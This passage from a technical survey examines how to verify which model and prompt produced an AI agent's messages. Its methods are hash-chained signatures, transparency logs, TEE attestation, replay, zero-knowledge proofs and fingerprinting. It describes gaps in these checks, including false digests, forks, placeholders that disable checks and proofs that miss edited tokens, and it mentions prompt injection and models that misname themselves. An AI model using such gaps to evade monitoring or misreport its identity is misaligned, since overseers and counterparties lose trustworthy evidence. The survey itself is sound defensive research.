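$$h_i = H(r_i), \qquad \sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, h_i)$$

The first record has no predecessor, so $h_0$ is instead the hash of an opening note containing both companies' names and a random number from each.

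The supplier receives $r_i$ and $\sigma_i$. It checks that the turn number has gone up by one, that $h_{i-1}$ matches the hash it computed a turn earlier, that the copied reply is the one it sent, and that the signature verifies.

The signature on $h_{12}$ covers all 12 turns. Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, so two versions of the session that end in the same $h_{12}$ must have the same record 12, including the $h_{11}$ inside it. By the same reasoning, they have the same record 11, and so on back to the start.

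This argument works only if each record has one possible reading. If the software joined the fields with nothing between them, turn 1 with the message "2 seals" would produce the same text as turn 12 with the message " seals". The usual solution is to write the length of each field in front of it.

### Five changes to the pump order

| Change | What happens to the chain | What the supplier can check |
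|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the price in turn 4 from $9 to $6 | $h_4$ changes, but record 5 still contains the old $h_4$ | The link between records 4 and 5 fails |
| Someone deletes turn 5 | The numbers jump from 4 to 6, and record 6 contains $h_5$ | The numbering and the link both fail |
| An eavesdropper resends turn 8 | The record contains $h_7$, but the supplier expects turn 9 and $h_8$ | The numbering and the link both fail |
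| The manufacturer signs two versions of turn 7 | Both contain $h_6$, and both verify | Nothing fails unless someone compares the two versions |
| The manufacturer swaps the prompt at turn 7 and records the new digest | Every link and signature verifies | $H(P_7)$ differs from $H(P_6)$ |

The first two rows assume a forger who leaves the chain invalid. But the manufacturer has the signing key, so after editing turn 4 it can recompute records 5 to 12 and sign the new $h_{12}$, which produces a valid chain. The supplier can still expose the edit because it saved the original $h_{12}$ with the manufacturer's signature. An auditor who sees only the manufacturer's copy can't detect the change.

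Deleting turns from the end is easier. If the manufacturer drops turns 11 and 12, the first ten records still form a valid chain and no number is missing. Both companies should therefore sign a closing record that gives the number of turns.

The chain protects against replays more simply than the list of nonces described earlier, because the supplier only has to store the latest hash of each open session. A record from one session also fails verification in another, because the sessions started from different random numbers.

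A session with two valid versions of the same turn has a *fork*. The manufacturer might order 400 seals from the supplier in turn 7 and show its bank a version of that turn that orders 100. A fork can also happen by accident, for example if the manufacturer restores its server from a backup made after turn 6 and the software, with no record of the first turn 7, writes a second. Anyone who has both versions can prove that the key signed both, but cannot tell from the signatures which one the manufacturer meant.

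The chain stays intact after the prompt swap. The software recorded a different value in one field, and the supplier will only notice if it compares that field from turn to turn. The comparison also shows which messages came before the change, so the supplier can keep the prices from turns 1 to 6 and ask about the delivery address in turn 7. It should expect false alarms. For example, a system prompt that includes today's date gets a new digest at midnight, so the operator would do better to put the date in a message.

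### When the signer records the wrong digest

If the manufacturer rewrites the prompt at turn 7 but its software keeps recording the old prompt's digest, every check on the chain still succeeds, because the signing software supplies the digest and can supply any value.

An honest operator can also record something false. If a reseller passes the turn 7 request to a cheaper model, the manufacturer's software will still record the model it asked for. The software can instead copy the model name from the provider's response, which would include a declared fallback, but then the record is accurate only if the provider names the model truthfully. The recorded messages can also differ from what the model received, because the software could chain the real turns 1 to 6 and send the model an altered version of them.

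If the software hashes the prompt only when the session opens, an intruder can edit the prompt at turn 7 without changing the digest. Hashing the text the software is about to send to the provider, every time, reveals that edit in record 7, unless the intruder can also change the signing software.

The digest is still worth recording. Suppose a former employee later hands over the prompt that the agent really used at turn 7. The supplier can hash it and show that the manufacturer signed a false record. Without a digest, the manufacturer would have made no claim about its prompt that the supplier could disprove. During the session, the supplier still needs evidence from outside the manufacturer.

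### A proposed format for session records

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI each have their own log format. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format, so that one auditing tool could read all their logs. A record lists the events of a session in order: messages, tool calls, tool results, pieces of the model's reasoning and "system events" such as a change of permissions. It must name the main model and its provider, and may also name the model behind each message.

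The model name on each message is the most useful field for detecting a swap, but it is optional. The format has no field for a prompt digest, though operators can add their own fields. Birkholz and colleagues suggest logging a change of prompt as a system event. This is weaker than including a digest in every record, because a reader would notice a missing digest but not an event that the software failed to log.

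The format also has no hash chain. Entries refer to each other by labels, and a single signature covers the whole record. The signature goes in a *COSE_Sign1* envelope, a standard container for signed data, which has four parts:

1. A protected header names the signature algorithm and the signer.
2. An unprotected header gives a summary, including the session's identifier, the agent's vendor and the start time.
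3. The payload is the record itself, which the operator can also send separately.
4. The signature covers the protected header and the payload.

The signature does not cover the unprotected header, so anyone who handles the envelope could change the start time in the summary without invalidating the signature. A careful reader should use the start time in the payload instead.

Birkholz and colleagues require the software to sign only when the conversation ends or at defined checkpoints, and they note that nobody can detect changes made before then. If the manufacturer signed only once, after turn 12, it could rewrite turn 4 at any time before then. Signing every turn and sending each signature to the supplier at once shortens that period to a single turn. The format would allow this if the two companies made every turn a checkpoint.

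The proposal lists seven goals, including a common structure for all vendors, records that help to detect unusual behaviour, and compliance with regulation. The first goal is to assure a reader that the recorded conversation is the one that took place. A signature alone can't do this. According to the proposal's security section, a valid signature "does not guarantee the truthfulness of its contents", and an agent that controls its own recording can leave entries out or invent them. Birkholz and colleagues were less careful in slides for an IETF meeting, where they promised "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

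They do suggest two ways to get closer. A record can list the agent and the program that recorded it separately, so a reader can judge whether that program was independent. An operator can also register the signed record with a *transparency service*, which keeps a public log that nobody can edit and issues a dated receipt. Without the receipt, the manufacturer could later claim that a thief had its key and signed the record on another day.

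Keeping complete records conflicts with privacy. Birkholz and colleagues compared eleven regulatory and industry frameworks and recommend keeping records for at least 12 months. The EU's AI Act requires at least six months, and the US government's rules for cloud services require 12 months in active storage and another 18 in an archive. But the records may contain passwords, personal details or company secrets that the operator may need to delete sooner. Deleting a message from a signed record makes the signature fail. If the record instead contains a hash of each message combined with a random number, the operator can delete the message itself and the signature still verifies. The random number prevents anyone from guessing the text and checking the guess against the hash.

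The proposal has no official standing yet. In March 2026, its authors asked the IETF either to create a small working group for it or to give it to the group that works on vCon, a format for recorded conversations. *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a set of IETF slides from July, introduces the proposed format to the vCon group, and *vCon Agent Session* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) describes how to store an agent's session in a vCon file. The latest version of the main proposal, posted by Birkholz and colleagues on August 31, is still an individual submission. It is intended to become a standard, but any engineer can post such a draft, and it lapses after six months unless renewed.

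### Why an outside witness helps

The supplier can catch the manufacturer rewriting the pump order because it has a copy, but a company considering business with the same agent next year has none. The manufacturer could give that company a log in which every past order went smoothly. All the hashes and signatures could be valid even if the manufacturer had written the whole log the night before.

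*The Agent Record* (1F916 Maintainer, 2026) proposes a solution based on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A *registry* keeps a log of events for each agent, in which every event contains the hash of the one before. The registry also combines the events into a *Merkle tree* by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, the *root*, remains. The project's own registry signs the latest root every five minutes.

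Suppose the manufacturer logs each turn of the pump order as an event. A *witness*, which is a party independent of the registry, visits after turn 8 and saves the root $R_8$. It visits again after turn 12. The tree's structure is such that

$$R_{12} = H(1,\ R_8,\ R_{9\text{-}12}),$$

where $R_{9\text{-}12}$ is the root of a small tree over the last four turns, and the 1 marks a hash that combines two others. The witness then does the following:

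1. It fetches $R_{12}$ and checks the registry's signature.
2. It asks for proof that the new log extends the old one. Here the proof is the single hash $R_{9\text{-}12}$.
3. It puts its own saved $R_8$ and the proof into the formula and compares the result with $R_{12}$.
4. If they match, it signs $R_{12}$ too and publishes this *countersignature* somewhere the registry can't write.

If the manufacturer and the registry had rewritten turn 7 between the two visits, their new tree would contain a different $R_8$. To pass the third step, they would need two inputs with the same hash. The manufacturer's signing key wouldn't help, because the witness holds the old root and the manufacturer can't change that copy.

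The witness doesn't have to read the order. In a log of a million events, such a proof takes about 20 hashes. The manufacturer can also show its bank that turn 7 is in the log by supplying four hashes, while keeping the other eleven turns private.

A witness can't protect anything it hasn't seen. Two agents may finish 12 turns in less than five minutes, before the registry signs a root, and a registry that colludes with the manufacturer could then still rewrite the whole session. The registry could also fork the log and show one version to the supplier and another to the witness. Somebody has to compare the roots each party received to detect this, which is why 1F916 Maintainer wants several independent witnesses. The manufacturer may also never log an order that went badly. If the agent submits an event and the registry drops it, the agent may at least have a signed receipt to prove it.

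Some of the detailed rules come from mistakes in the project's own software. For example, a witness's first countersignature on a log doesn't count as evidence of continuity, since the witness has no earlier root to compare. Otherwise a registry could rewrite a log, give it a new name and get a witness to sign it as new. Software that checks an agent's exported history must give one of four verdicts:

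| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | All proofs verify, and a witness the verifier chose has confirmed that the log extends an earlier one |
| Consistent-unwitnessed | All proofs verify under a registry key the verifier already had, but no chosen witness has confirmed them |
| Unanchored | All proofs verify, but every key came with the history itself |
| Diverged | A proof fails, a key is wrong or a witness has refused to sign |

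An unanchored history proves very little, because a forger can generate new keys, sign an invented history with them and send both. The project's own verifier had accepted keys supplied this way, and two outside reviewers each found a case of it within a day. The project then found another flaw itself, which let an attacker forge proofs once a log had more than about 4.3 billion events.

*The Agent Record* has no required field for a model or a prompt, but an agent can *seal* any file by logging its hash. The design uses seals mainly for memory. At the start of a session, the agent hashes its stored notes and compares the result with the seal to tell whether anyone has edited them. The manufacturer could seal the agent's system prompt too. 1F916 Maintainer accepts that an operator with full control of the software can make the agent do anything, and claims only that the design keeps the operator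 from denying it. That holds if the operator alters something already sealed or logged. An operator that seals one prompt and runs another can still deny the switch, since no hash of the second prompt exists.

The August 12, 2026 version is an individual draft, intended only for informational status, that expires in February 2027. It describes a working registry with more than 600 agents. The project's own condition is that two outsiders must build verifiers from the text alone and get identical results. Nobody had built such a verifier when the project posted the draft.

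### Providers that check the session's context

Anthropic and Google already check a session's history, although for a different purpose. Their models reason before they answer, and the providers return the encrypted reasoning to the operator. The operator's software sends it back at the next turn so the model can build on it.

Anthropic calls such a piece of reasoning a thinking block. These blocks cause the errors described earlier, which operators can get when they edit the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message. According to Anthropic's developer page *Preserved thinking*, operators can avoid the error by choosing a setting that makes Anthropic drop the block, list it in the response as dropped, and let the model answer without it. A block is tied to what came before it much as two records are linked in a signed session, except that only Anthropic can check the tie.

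The check could catch an intruder who adds a new delivery address to the prompt at turn 7 without knowing about thinking blocks. The request would fail, and someone at the manufacturer might investigate. An intruder who also deletes the old blocks would get an answer. The model would lose its earlier reasoning, but the session would continue under the new prompt. The check therefore makes editing the conversation history less convenient but doesn't prevent a swap.

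Changing the model doesn't cause an error. The operator keeps sending the full history, and Anthropic drops any reasoning blocks the new model can't read. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1. If the session returns to Fable 5.1, that model can read its own blocks again, provided the operator kept them. According to Anthropic's release notes for Claude Fable 5.2, a conversation that switches to that model keeps the reasoning of several others, including Opus 5.5. When a classifier blocks a request and a fallback model takes over, the fallback model gets the text of the negotiation but not the reasoning behind it, so it may have a record that the agent accepted $9 per seal but not of why.

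For Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also restricts the use of a block's reasoning to the customer account it came from and any accounts linked to that one. If the manufacturer sold its agent halfway through the order, the buyer could continue the session from its own account, but Anthropic would drop the earlier reasoning without returning an error to the buyer or notifying the supplier.

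In a support article, also called *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic says the context check is meant to prevent *distillation*, in this case the unauthorised use of Claude's output, especially its reasoning, to train other models. Such models could gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The check on accounts is also meant to keep private information in the reasoning from anyone who obtains a leaked transcript. Anthropic began the context check with new customers, where it sees most distillation. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, while on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to everyone.

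Google's version is narrower. *Thought signatures* describes encrypted representations of the model's reasoning attached to its answers. When a Gemini 3 model calls a tool, the operator must return the signature with the tool's result, or the request fails. If the model calls several tools at once, only the first call has a signature. Google doesn't check signatures from earlier turns. For plain text, it only recommends returning them, because answers may be worse without them.

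Google describes errors for missing signatures, not for an edited system prompt. An operator that imports a history from another company's model has no Gemini signatures to return, so Google's documentation lets it insert a fixed placeholder that turns the check off. The purchasing agent could use this placeholder if it moved to Gemini at turn 7, in the middle of a tool call. This exception is reasonable for a feature meant to keep the model's reasoning intact, but it means the check can't serve as evidence that Gemini wrote the earlier turns.

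Neither the operator nor the supplier can verify a thought signature or Anthropic's blocks with a public key, as they could a digital signature. Google and Anthropic use these checks on what their customers send, but the customers get no matching proof of what the provider did. If either company altered a prompt after receiving it, as Anthropic had planned to do for some requests to Fable 5, the operator's history would be unchanged and the next request would pass. The supplier in the pump order gets even less, because it never receives the blocks and couldn't read them if it did.

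### The cost to honest operators

Operators have ordinary reasons to edit a session. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software often replaces older turns with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Other software inserts reminders into earlier messages or changes the list of tools partway through. Any of these edits can make a session fail Anthropic's check, and Anthropic thinks compaction is probably the most common reason customers have to change their code.

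Anthropic offers replacements for two of them, both still in beta. It can do the compaction itself, keeping the latest turns word for word, and operators can add or remove tools without editing earlier turns. An operator that isn't ready to change its code can let Anthropic drop the affected blocks. The model may then produce much more output, which the operator pays for, so Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary measure. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, suggests that operators also use this setting to log which blocks Anthropic drops and find where their own software edits transcripts.

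Removing sensitive text is more disruptive. If the supplier's bank details appear in turn 3 and the manufacturer wants to remove them after turn 9, the manufacturer should, according to Anthropic, also delete every thinking block that came after the details first appeared, since the reasoning may repeat them. The model then continues without its reasoning from most of the negotiation, but leaving the bank details in would be worse.

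A signed session must also record compaction. If the manufacturer's software summarises turns 1 to 6 before turn 7, the chain still contains the original messages, but the model that writes turn 7 has read only the summary. A supplier who looked at the chain would wrongly assume that the model had seen the exact prices. The software should therefore add a record with the summary's hash and the numbers of the turns it replaced, and leave the original records unchanged. If the agent then orders at the wrong price, the two companies can compare the summary with turn 4 to see whether the summary already contained the mistake.

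## Tying the key to the model and the prompt

In a signed session, the manufacturer's software supplies the hash of the system prompt, so it can record one prompt and send the model another. The supplier needs a hash that the manufacturer can't choose. Attestation can provide one, because the manufacturer can't make the signing hardware sign a false statement, even though it runs that hardware.

The hardware is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected part of a machine. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, so other programs, including the host's operating system, can't read or change what runs inside. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and Nvidia builds similar protection into the H100, a graphics processor that can run the model.

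### How attestation works

Suppose the manufacturer runs its purchasing agent inside a TEE, using a model whose weights it has downloaded.

1. The hardware hashes the agent's code as it loads. The result is called a *measurement*.
2. The code loads the weights $W$ and the system prompt $P$ and hashes them too.
3. The code creates a keypair inside the TEE. The signing key $sk_T$ never leaves it.
4. The supplier sends a nonce $n$, and the hardware signs the hashes and the new public key with a key that belongs to the chip:

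$$A = \mathrm{Sign}\big(sk_{\text{chip}},\ (H(\text{code}),\ H(W),\ H(P),\ pk_T,\ n)\big)$$

5. The supplier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and makes sure the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares the three hashes with *reference values*, which are the hashes of the versions it approved.
6. At each turn $i$, the code signs the model's answer $y_i$ together with the input $x_i$ that led to it:

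$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}\big(sk_T,\ (H(W),\ H(P),\ H(x_i),\ H(y_i),\ n_i)\big)$$

Suppose the manufacturer changes the prompt before turn 7. If it loads the new prompt into the running program, the code puts the new hash into $\sigma_7$. If it restarts the program, the code creates a new key, and the supplier sees a key mismatch and asks for a new attestation. If the manufacturer rewrites the code to keep reporting the old hash, the hash of the code changes. The supplier can rely on this only if someone it trusts has read the approved code and confirmed that it hashes what the model receives.

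Some designs keep one long-lived signing key instead. The hardware stores it encrypted and unlocks it only when the measurements match the approved ones. The agent then keeps the same key after a restart but loses access to it after an unapproved change.

Either way, the supplier gets evidence that the runtime signs only what the declared model wrote under the declared prompt, which is the weakest assumption behind trusting a familiar agent.

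A pump supplier is unlikely to know which hashes to expect. RFC 9334, the IETF's standard architecture for attestation, separates the party that appraises the measurements from the party that acts on the result, so the supplier could pay a specialist firm to keep the reference values and do the comparison.

### A test with a substituted digest

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested these checks on one workstation, using a software emulation of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores and signs measurements. One of the emulated chip's registers held a digest that stood for the model. The signed statement also covered a nonce and the hash of a record of the agent's actions.

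| What Sokolov presented to the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| The approved digest and a new nonce | Accepted |
| A different digest in place of the model's | Valid signature, but the digest did not match the reference value |
| An old statement in reply to a new nonce | Rejected as out of date |
| A forged record attached to a genuine statement | Rejected |

The second result matters most for detecting a swap. The signature was valid because the emulated chip had correctly signed the contents of its registers. Only the comparison exposed the substitution, so a supplier that checked just the signature would have accepted the wrong model.

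Sokolov acknowledges that this test establishes little. The chip was emulated, so it protected nothing, the agent's record was invented, and the checker did not verify a chip maker's certificates. The digests were labels Sokolov chose, not hashes of real models. The test therefore shows that the checks work together, but not that a real machine would measure a real model correctly or resist a determined operator.

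### What three systems bind, and what it costs

Two systems have measured real models on real hardware, both using Intel's TEE with an Nvidia H100. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a test environment for regulators who want evidence of how an agent behaves before its release. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that lets several parties ask a model questions about one another's private data.

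A third system covers an agent's *guardrail*, a program that checks its inputs, actions or answers, but not its model. Users normally have to trust the developer's claim that the guardrail ran. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an open-source guardrail in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. The hardware measures the guardrail and the code around it. The developer then loads the agent, which is not measured, so that its design stays private.

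| | KNOX | Trusted Model Environment | Proof-of-Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signed statement covers | Weights, input and output of each model call; a record of the agent's actions | Weights, system prompt, input and output | Guardrail code, response and usually the input |
| Would it reveal a swapped model? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would it reveal a swapped prompt? | Only to someone who can check the whole input | Yes, given a reference value for the prompt | No |
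| Measured overhead | Under 1% | Under 0.2%, plus about a minute to hash the weights at startup | 25–38% more time, plus 0.1 seconds per attestation |

KNOX treats the system prompt as part of the input, which changes every turn, so the supplier couldn't tell a new prompt from a new message unless it saw the full input. The Trusted Model Environment suits the pump order better because its statement lists the prompt separately.

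The overheads in the table are not directly comparable. The figures for KNOX and the Trusted Model Environment exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, which is below 7% in the benchmarks they cite. Jin and colleagues compared their TEE with an ordinary server, so their figure includes encryption and the longer route that network traffic takes. They also needed a larger machine, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of about $0.01.

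Signing takes little time. In KNOX, each hardware signature took about 4 milliseconds, and each signature with a key created inside the TEE took about 0.1 milliseconds. All the measured models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Jin and colleagues tested their system by altering the guardrail's code, the attestation and the response, and the checks caught every alteration. But they warn against presenting a proof of guardrail as proof of safety. The guardrail can make mistakes, and in their tests Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A malicious developer can study the open-source guardrail and craft an agent that gets past it. A bug in the measured code could also let the unmeasured agent bypass the guardrail.

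### When the prompt is secret

The manufacturer may not want to show the supplier its system prompt, which could contain the highest price it is willing to pay. It can publish a *commitment* instead:

$$C = H(r, P)$$

Here $r$ is a long random number that protects the prompt from guessing. The TEE can then attest that the prompt it loaded matches $C$. Duddu and He assume that the owner of a secret prompt publishes such a commitment, because otherwise an outsider has nothing to compare the attested hash with.

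If the attested prompt matches $C$ at turns 2 and 7, the supplier knows that the prompt has not changed. The supplier still needs an auditor to learn whether the prompt ever contained the $20,000 limit. The auditor can check $P$ and $r$ against $C$. In a later dispute, the manufacturer could also reveal $P$ and $r$ to a court.

It would be better to enforce the limit in code than in the prompt. A model may fail to follow an instruction, but a few lines of ordinary code can reliably reject any order above $20,000. The manufacturer could publish that code and have the TEE measure it, as Proof-of-Guardrail does. The check would contain no language model to trick, and the prompt could stay secret and even change. A signed mandate with the same limit would achieve much of this without special hardware, since the supplier could enforce it.

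### Does attestation settle who is acting?

Attestation can show the supplier which model and prompt are producing the messages. But the agent can still act differently than it did when the supplier approved it, even if the model and prompt hashes stay the same.

Text that arrives later, such as hidden instructions in a data sheet, can override an approved prompt. KNOX is designed to stop the agent from acting on such text. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a separate model turns the user's request into an ordered list of exact tool calls, and a monitor blocks any call that departs from the list. In tests with three models, the monitor blocked every such call.

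A purchasing agent can't easily work this way, because the details of an order, such as 400 seals at $9 each, aren't settled at the start. If the list left the quantity and address open, an attacker could set them through hidden instructions.

In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) points out that an attested agent can also silently acquire a new tool, such as a web browser, while its credentials remain valid. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the tool list in the agent's certificate and refusing access if the current list doesn't match. For open-source tools the hash covers the code, but for closed ones it covers only the public description. The company behind a closed payment tool could change what the tool does without changing the hash.

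Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs, and anyone who obtained a chip's attestation key could sign false measurements.

Nor do the measurements identify the operator, so the supplier still needs the certificate and the mandate to know who will pay.

### Replaying the input

A verifier can also check the model by rerunning the declared model on the recorded input from turn 7 and comparing the output with the message the agent sent. This doesn't require a TEE, but the same model often gives different answers to the same input.

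Random word choice causes part of the variation, and rounding causes the rest. A computer rounds after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. A server may change that order depending on how many requests it processes together. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that hosted models therefore vary even at temperature 0. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed *seed*, the number from which software computes its random choices, replayed exactly.

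*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the seed to check models that are not perfectly repeatable. A verifier that knows the seed can work out almost exactly which token the declared model should have chosen at each step. Rounding errors occasionally change a choice, but using a different model does so much more often. With at most 300 tokens of output, the method almost perfectly separated a model from a copy whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits. An entirely different model should be even easier to detect, and a dozen messages about pump parts could well contain 300 tokens.

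Providers could also remove the rounding differences. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server generates text the usual fast way, then checks it using the same model with a fixed order of additions. If a token differs, the server goes back and corrects it.

The greater obstacle is access. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer of a closed model never has the weights, the hidden text in the input or the seed. The pump supplier doesn't have them either, and may not even know the manufacturer's prompt. The manufacturer could give an auditor everything needed to replay a downloadable model, but only the provider could do so for a closed one, and the provider may be the party under suspicion.

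Without the seed, a verifier can only judge whether two answers look alike. Zhou measured this similarity for nine models from seven providers, using a score that is 1 when two texts match character for character. Repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987, but those from Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Answers from different providers scored 0.114 on average, so replay could barely distinguish Kimi K2.5 from another model. Zhou's pass mark for prose is 0.10, which is below that average, so many substitute models would pass. Combining several measures of similarity, as Zhou also proposes, may help.

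Zhou also calculates how much a series of successful replays proves. Suppose a substitute model fails the check on a fraction $p$ of inputs. It passes $n$ independent checks with probability $(1-p)^n$. If it passes all of them, the verifier can conclude with confidence $1-\alpha$ that

$$p \le 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

After 50 successful checks, the verifier can be 99% confident that $p$ is at most about 9%. But a swap in one turn of a 12-turn session affects only 8% of the messages, so random checks could easily miss it. An auditor should replay turn 7 whether or not it is randomly selected, because it contains the delivery address.

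### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing the weights or the prompt, that the declared model produced an answer. The supplier would need only the proof and a published commitment to the weights, not a TEE or a copy of the model. But producing the proof takes a lot of computation.

According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. For the two systems with published times for running the model normally, adding proofs made it roughly 10 to 1,000 times slower. *Sable* (2026) reports that Anthropic's FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter the model uses. For a model that uses 20 billion parameters per token, that would be about 11 seconds for 1,000 tokens. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 54 times as long per parameter, though on older hardware.

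*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof of a coding assistant's whole run that took about 100 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check. These times would be tolerable for pump parts that take days to ship, but a provider that answers millions of requests a day would find the extra computing much harder to justify.

Song's more basic objection is that most such systems prove a different computation from the one the provider runs. They replace the model's arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which suits the proofs better, but a provider's servers use rounded decimals. Over a long answer the two results can diverge, and an honest provider then can't prove the answer it sent.

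Song's system proves parts of the real computation and allows for rounding. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and hidden prompts, so it can't quietly use another prompt. After each answer, the system picks random parts of the computation to prove. If a fraction $s$ of the computation is wrong, the chance that $k$ random checks all miss it is

$$(1-s)^k.$$

A provider that used a cheaper model for all of turn 7 would almost certainly fail. At the default settings, however, it could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. This is a serious weakness for the pump order, because changing a few tokens in the address could redirect the delivery. Lowering the limit to 10% would multiply the proving work by 6.6 and could still miss a changed address in a long message. Song explicitly excludes such small edits from the system's guarantees.

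It is also still slow, taking 450 seconds for a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Song has not yet completed the mathematical argument that this faster version keeps the weights secret.

Other researchers save time in similar ways. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduced the proving time for a small model from 1,256 to 277 seconds by proving only 7 of 47 sections. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a model's entire computation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove it. But the faster method's security rests partly on experiments showing that different models' internal values are easy to tell apart. Each proof also reveals some of the weights, so a provider of a closed model might refuse to use it.

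### Which services offer attested inference

In May 2026, the largest model services did not provide any of this evidence with their ordinary responses. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as it stood on May 22. None offered attested inference through its model API, and none offered zero-knowledge proofs. The review did not cover smaller specialist services.

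Google and Amazon rent out TEEs but had not connected them to their model services. Anthropic had published a technical report on running models in protected machines (June 2025, cited by Jin and colleagues), but Ansari found no such option in the company's product documentation. Ansari concludes that the technology exists and that providers have chosen not to offer it, and estimates that they could do so within two to three years if regulators required it.

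The manufacturer can therefore rent a TEE and run a downloadable model there, which would give the supplier attested hashes of the weights and the prompt. The manufacturer might have to accept a less capable model, since the best ones are closed.

Alternatively, the manufacturer can keep its closed model and attest only the software that calls it. Jin and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, which ran outside their TEE. Their measured code specifies how the agent contacts the provider and can check that it has reached the genuine service. If such code also fixed the model name and the prompt, the supplier could detect whether the manufacturer had changed either. The supplier would still depend on the provider to run the requested model, and would not notice if the provider silently sent turn 7 to another one.

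## Recognising a model from its answers

If a provider silently sends the purchasing agent's turn 7 to another model, the signature still verifies, and attestation of the manufacturer's own software shows nothing unusual. The only trace may be in the answer itself. Asking the agent which model it runs on doesn't help. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that one DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. Every substitute model Tian tested claimed to be the model it had replaced when given a system prompt like those a reseller might add.

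Researchers try to recognise a model by its fingerprint, a statistical pattern in its answers. Several tests now tell dozens of models apart with few mistakes by comparing many answers. Otsuka and colleagues reject behaviour as an identity signal because it varies from run to run, but they are describing single actions, so their objection can be consistent with these results.

Suppose two models are asked to pick a random digit. Model A answers 7 in 60% of cases and model B in 30%. A single 7 is only twice as likely to come from A as from B, so it is weak evidence. Over 50 requests, A will answer 7 about 30 times and B about 15 times. A verifier that guesses A when it counts at least 23 sevens, and B otherwise, will be wrong less than 2% of the time, whichever model it is testing. Real preferences can be even stronger. Tian found that Google's open model Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of new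 conversations.

Otsuka and colleagues' objection still applies to ordinary authentication, which has to accept or refuse one request at a time. The supplier can't tell from turn 7 alone which model wrote it.

### Identification and verification

*Identification* means finding out which of several known models produced some answers. *Verification* means checking whether they came from the model the provider claims to be running.

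*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMmap, an early identification tool, could distinguish 42 model versions by their answers to eight questions. The simplest tools of this kind always pick a model from their list, so if the real model is missing, they return the most similar one listed.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, describes a simple form of verification. The verifier first collects answers from a trusted copy of the claimed model. It then puts $k$ of the same questions to the service under test, several times each, and computes

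$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}\big(\hat p_j^{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \hat p_j\big)$$

Here $\hat p_j^{\text{ref}}$ is the set of shares of each answer to question $j$ from the trusted copy, and $\hat p_j$ is the same for the service. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they become more different. The verifier accepts the claim if $s$ is at most a threshold $\tau$.

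With a lower threshold, the test accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine models. Bruckner measures false rejections by comparing two halves of one model's answers, and false acceptances by comparing answers from two different models. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal.

Model Equality Testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) turned verification into a formal statistical test. It compares two collections of answers character by character and estimates how likely such a large difference would be if the same model had written both. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models.

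The manufacturer can run these tests much more easily than the supplier, because it can send its provider any question as often as it likes. The supplier can only talk to the purchasing agent, whose system prompt may well restrict it to discussing pump parts.

### A verification test, step by step

The *rank-based uniformity test* comes from Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. The verifier needs its own copy of the claimed model, so the test works only for models whose weights anyone can download. Its null hypothesis, the assumption it tries to disprove, is that the service and the copy give every possible answer $y$ to every prompt $x$ with the same probability:

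$$H_0:\ \pi_{\text{service}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{copy}}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all } x, y$$

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a test ran as follows:

1. The verifier sends the service 100 prompts taken from real users' conversations and collects one short answer to each.
2. It generates 100 answers to each prompt with its own copy, using the same settings.
3. It gives every answer a score. At each token, the copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the positions of the tokens that appear in the answer. An answer made up entirely of the copy's first choices scores zero.
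4. For each prompt $i$, it works out where the service's score $s_i$ falls among the copy's $m = 100$ scores $s_{ij}$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{j : s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i \cdot \#\{j : s_{ij} = s_i\}\Big)$$

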